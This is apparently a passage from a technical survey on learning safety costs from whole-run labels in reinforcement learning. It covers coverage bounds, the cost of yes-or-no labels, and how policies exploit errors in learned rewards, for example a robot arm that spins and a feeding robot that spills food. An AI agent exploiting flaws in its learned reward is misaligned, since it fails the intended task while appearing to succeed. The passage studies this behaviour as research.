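If each label is the exact total over a run, surprisingly little is lost. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a simple procedure: fit a function of single steps whose totals match the labels, then use it as if somebody had labelled every step. They state their result for rewards, but it applies equally to nonnegative costs. With $n$ labelled runs of $T$ steps, the error in a policy's expected total is, with high probability, at most a constant times

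$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{K(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{C}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of candidate cost functions, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The important quantity is the coverage coefficient $K(\pi)$, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a step and how often the recorded policy took it.

The bound depends on coverage of steps, which is much easier to achieve than coverage of whole runs. Suppose the recorded drivers turned left or right at random at each of 20 junctions, and the new policy always turns left. It takes each left turn twice as often as they did, so $K(\pi)=2$. But only about one in a million recorded drives consists entirely of left turns. Earlier analyses of learning from whole-run labels often depended on coverage of whole runs.

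Step coverage is enough for accurate totals because the Markov property limits how far errors on different steps can cancel. Suppose drivers reach a junction by two roads, and the learned cost is 1 too high on one road and 1 too low on the other. For every total to be right, errors after the junction would have to cancel the error from the road each driver took. But what happens after the junction doesn't depend on that road, so some drives will combine errors that don't cancel, and their labels will reveal the mistake. Errors can still cancel if they are the same in every drive through the junction. The theorem therefore guarantees accurate totals for policies that the data cover, but not an accurate cost for each step.

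The red-light example fails the coverage condition. No recorded driver stopped after accelerating, so $K(\pi)$ is infinite for a policy that does. If recorded drivers had stopped on 1% of those approaches and the new policy always stopped, the coefficient would be at least 100. The bound would then be at least ten times as large as with a coefficient of 1, and matching the accuracy of that case would take at least 100 times as many runs.

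*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) defines a coefficient for how well labels on whole runs identify the costs of individual steps. The coefficient is the largest value, over pairs of candidate cost functions, of a ratio. Its numerator is the squared difference between their step costs, summed over each run and averaged over runs, and its denominator is the average squared difference between their totals. For costs A and B above, the totals never differ, so the coefficient is infinite. Now suppose 10% of drivers accelerate towards the light, and 1% of those stop. A and B differ by 1 on each acceleration and each crossing, so the numerator is $0.1+0.099=0.199$. Their totals differ only for the drivers who stop, so the denominator is 0.001 and the coefficient is at least 199. Part of Ren and Xie's bound on the number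 of runs needed grows in proportion to this coefficient, so a few drives that include acceleration without crossing are far more useful than many that include both or neither.

They also show that whole-run labels increase the number of runs needed, even with good coverage. When each label is a noisy measurement of the total reward, this number grows with $T^4$, compared with a known minimum of $T^3$ for step labels. The extra factor of $T$ appears even in a simple chain of choices where every action has a certain effect, so it comes from compressing many rewards into one label.

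### The price of a yes-or-no label

The result is very different when the label records only whether *every* step succeeded and the goal is to maximize how often that happens. This is equivalent to the standard MIL rule, under which a trajectory is unsafe if any step is unsafe. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of $2^T$ runs for $T$ steps, even with a coverage coefficient of at most 2. For 20 steps, their bound implies that the learner needs at least 262,144 runs to bring the expected shortfall in the success rate below one in eight.

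Suppose, for example, that each of 20 steps has one safe and one unsafe action, and the recorded drivers choose at random. About one drive in a million is safe, so almost every label shows only that at least one action was unsafe. If every step were labeled, a few dozen drives would almost certainly reveal all 20 safe actions.

Competent drivers avoid this extreme because many of their drives are safe. An untrained agent may not avoid it, and in RLSF's driving experiments every longer segment would have been unsafe. The theorem shows that good coverage doesn't make up for uninformative labels, but it covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that a typical safety problem is this hard. The favourable results for exact totals don't carry over to any of the four safety methods, because RLSF and TraCeS receive only yes-or-no verdicts, and SafeMIL and OSIL have only a record of which collection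 each run came from.

If an evaluator compares runs according to the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons have guarantees similar to those for totals. But the bound that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove contains a factor of $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total. With $V=5$, this factor is about 22,000. It arises because when two runs differ greatly, nearly every comparison favors the same run and gives little information about the size of the difference. These guarantees don't cover SafeMIL or OSIL, because no evaluator makes their comparisons.

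### Spurious features

Accelerating towards the light is a spurious feature, which means it correlates with danger in the data without causing it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar case in the video game CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin always on the right can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

The correlation can cause failures even when it is imperfect. In the reaching task that Tien and colleagues studied, runs with a high true reward also had slightly faster joint movements. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly, yet the policy trained on it folded the robot's arm and spun. It reached the target in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward gave the spinning policy an average score of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so the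 failure came from the learned reward rather than the training algorithm.

They also tested the effect of missing information by removing the food particles from the robot's observations in the feeding task. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded in 99% of attempts. With a reward learned from comparisons, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The robot could therefore do the task without observing the particles, provided it was trained on an accurate reward. A safety cost for driving might fail in the same way as the learned reward if its inputs left out pedestrians, even if a policy could drive well with the same sensors.

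A reward model can also fail when it has the right measurements. In the itch-scratching task, the model had all the position and force information it needed but did not learn what counts as a scratch, even with more data and a larger network. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a single input that recorded whether the robot had scratched successfully. This is a reason to give a safety-cost network inputs such as "the light is red and the car has crossed the line" instead of relying on it to learn them from run labels.

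### Optimisation seeks out the errors

A learned cost can be accurate on the recorded runs and still fail when a policy is trained to minimise it, because training favours policies whose costs are underestimated. Suppose training can choose among 100 policies, each with a true cost of 30 where the limit is 25, and the errors in their learned costs are independent and normally distributed. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the lowest learned cost is about 27.5, which is still above the limit, so training correctly rejects every policy. If the standard deviation is 10, the lowest learned cost is about 5, so training accepts a policy that is actually over the limit. Errors tend to be largest in states with little data, so minimising the learned cost tends to push the policy towards those states.

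Tien and colleagues observed this shift directly. The spinning robot moved much faster than anything in the data used to learn its reward. Their tests with noisy comparisons show how hard the problem is to detect beforehand. Rewards learned from noisy comparisons were closer to the true reward on the training data than those learned from perfect comparisons, but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited.

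The obvious remedy is to keep the policy near the training data, as SafeMIL and OSIL do by cloning. Adding a penalty to the reward for leaving the data doesn't always work. When Tien and colleagues tried this, performance got worse because the policy exploited errors in the network that estimated the penalty.

Another remedy is to keep every cost that fits the labels and judge each policy by the cost that makes that policy look worst. Ren and Xie's algorithm applies this principle, called pessimism, to rewards. In the red-light example, it would use cost B to judge the driver who stops and cost A to judge the driver who coasts through, so both would count as risky until a new drive separated the two steps. SafeMIL, OSIL, RLSF and TraCeS each train a policy against a single current estimate of the cost.

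Online learning can supply the missing drive, but choosing where to explore is difficult. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the environment meets a coverage condition, whole-run rewards can be nearly as good as step rewards here too. They also construct a two-step problem that is easy with step rewards, but with whole-run rewards needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the reward model. They also show that fitting a reward first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because the agent may never visit the places where it would learn that the reward is wrong. RLSF has the same weakness when the cost it has learned is too high.

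Chen and colleagues avoid the trap through optimism. Their algorithm favours estimates that fit the data reasonably well and predict a high reward, and the agent then tries what looks promising. With a safety cost, the same principle would lead the agent to coast through a red light because cost B implies that this might be harmless.
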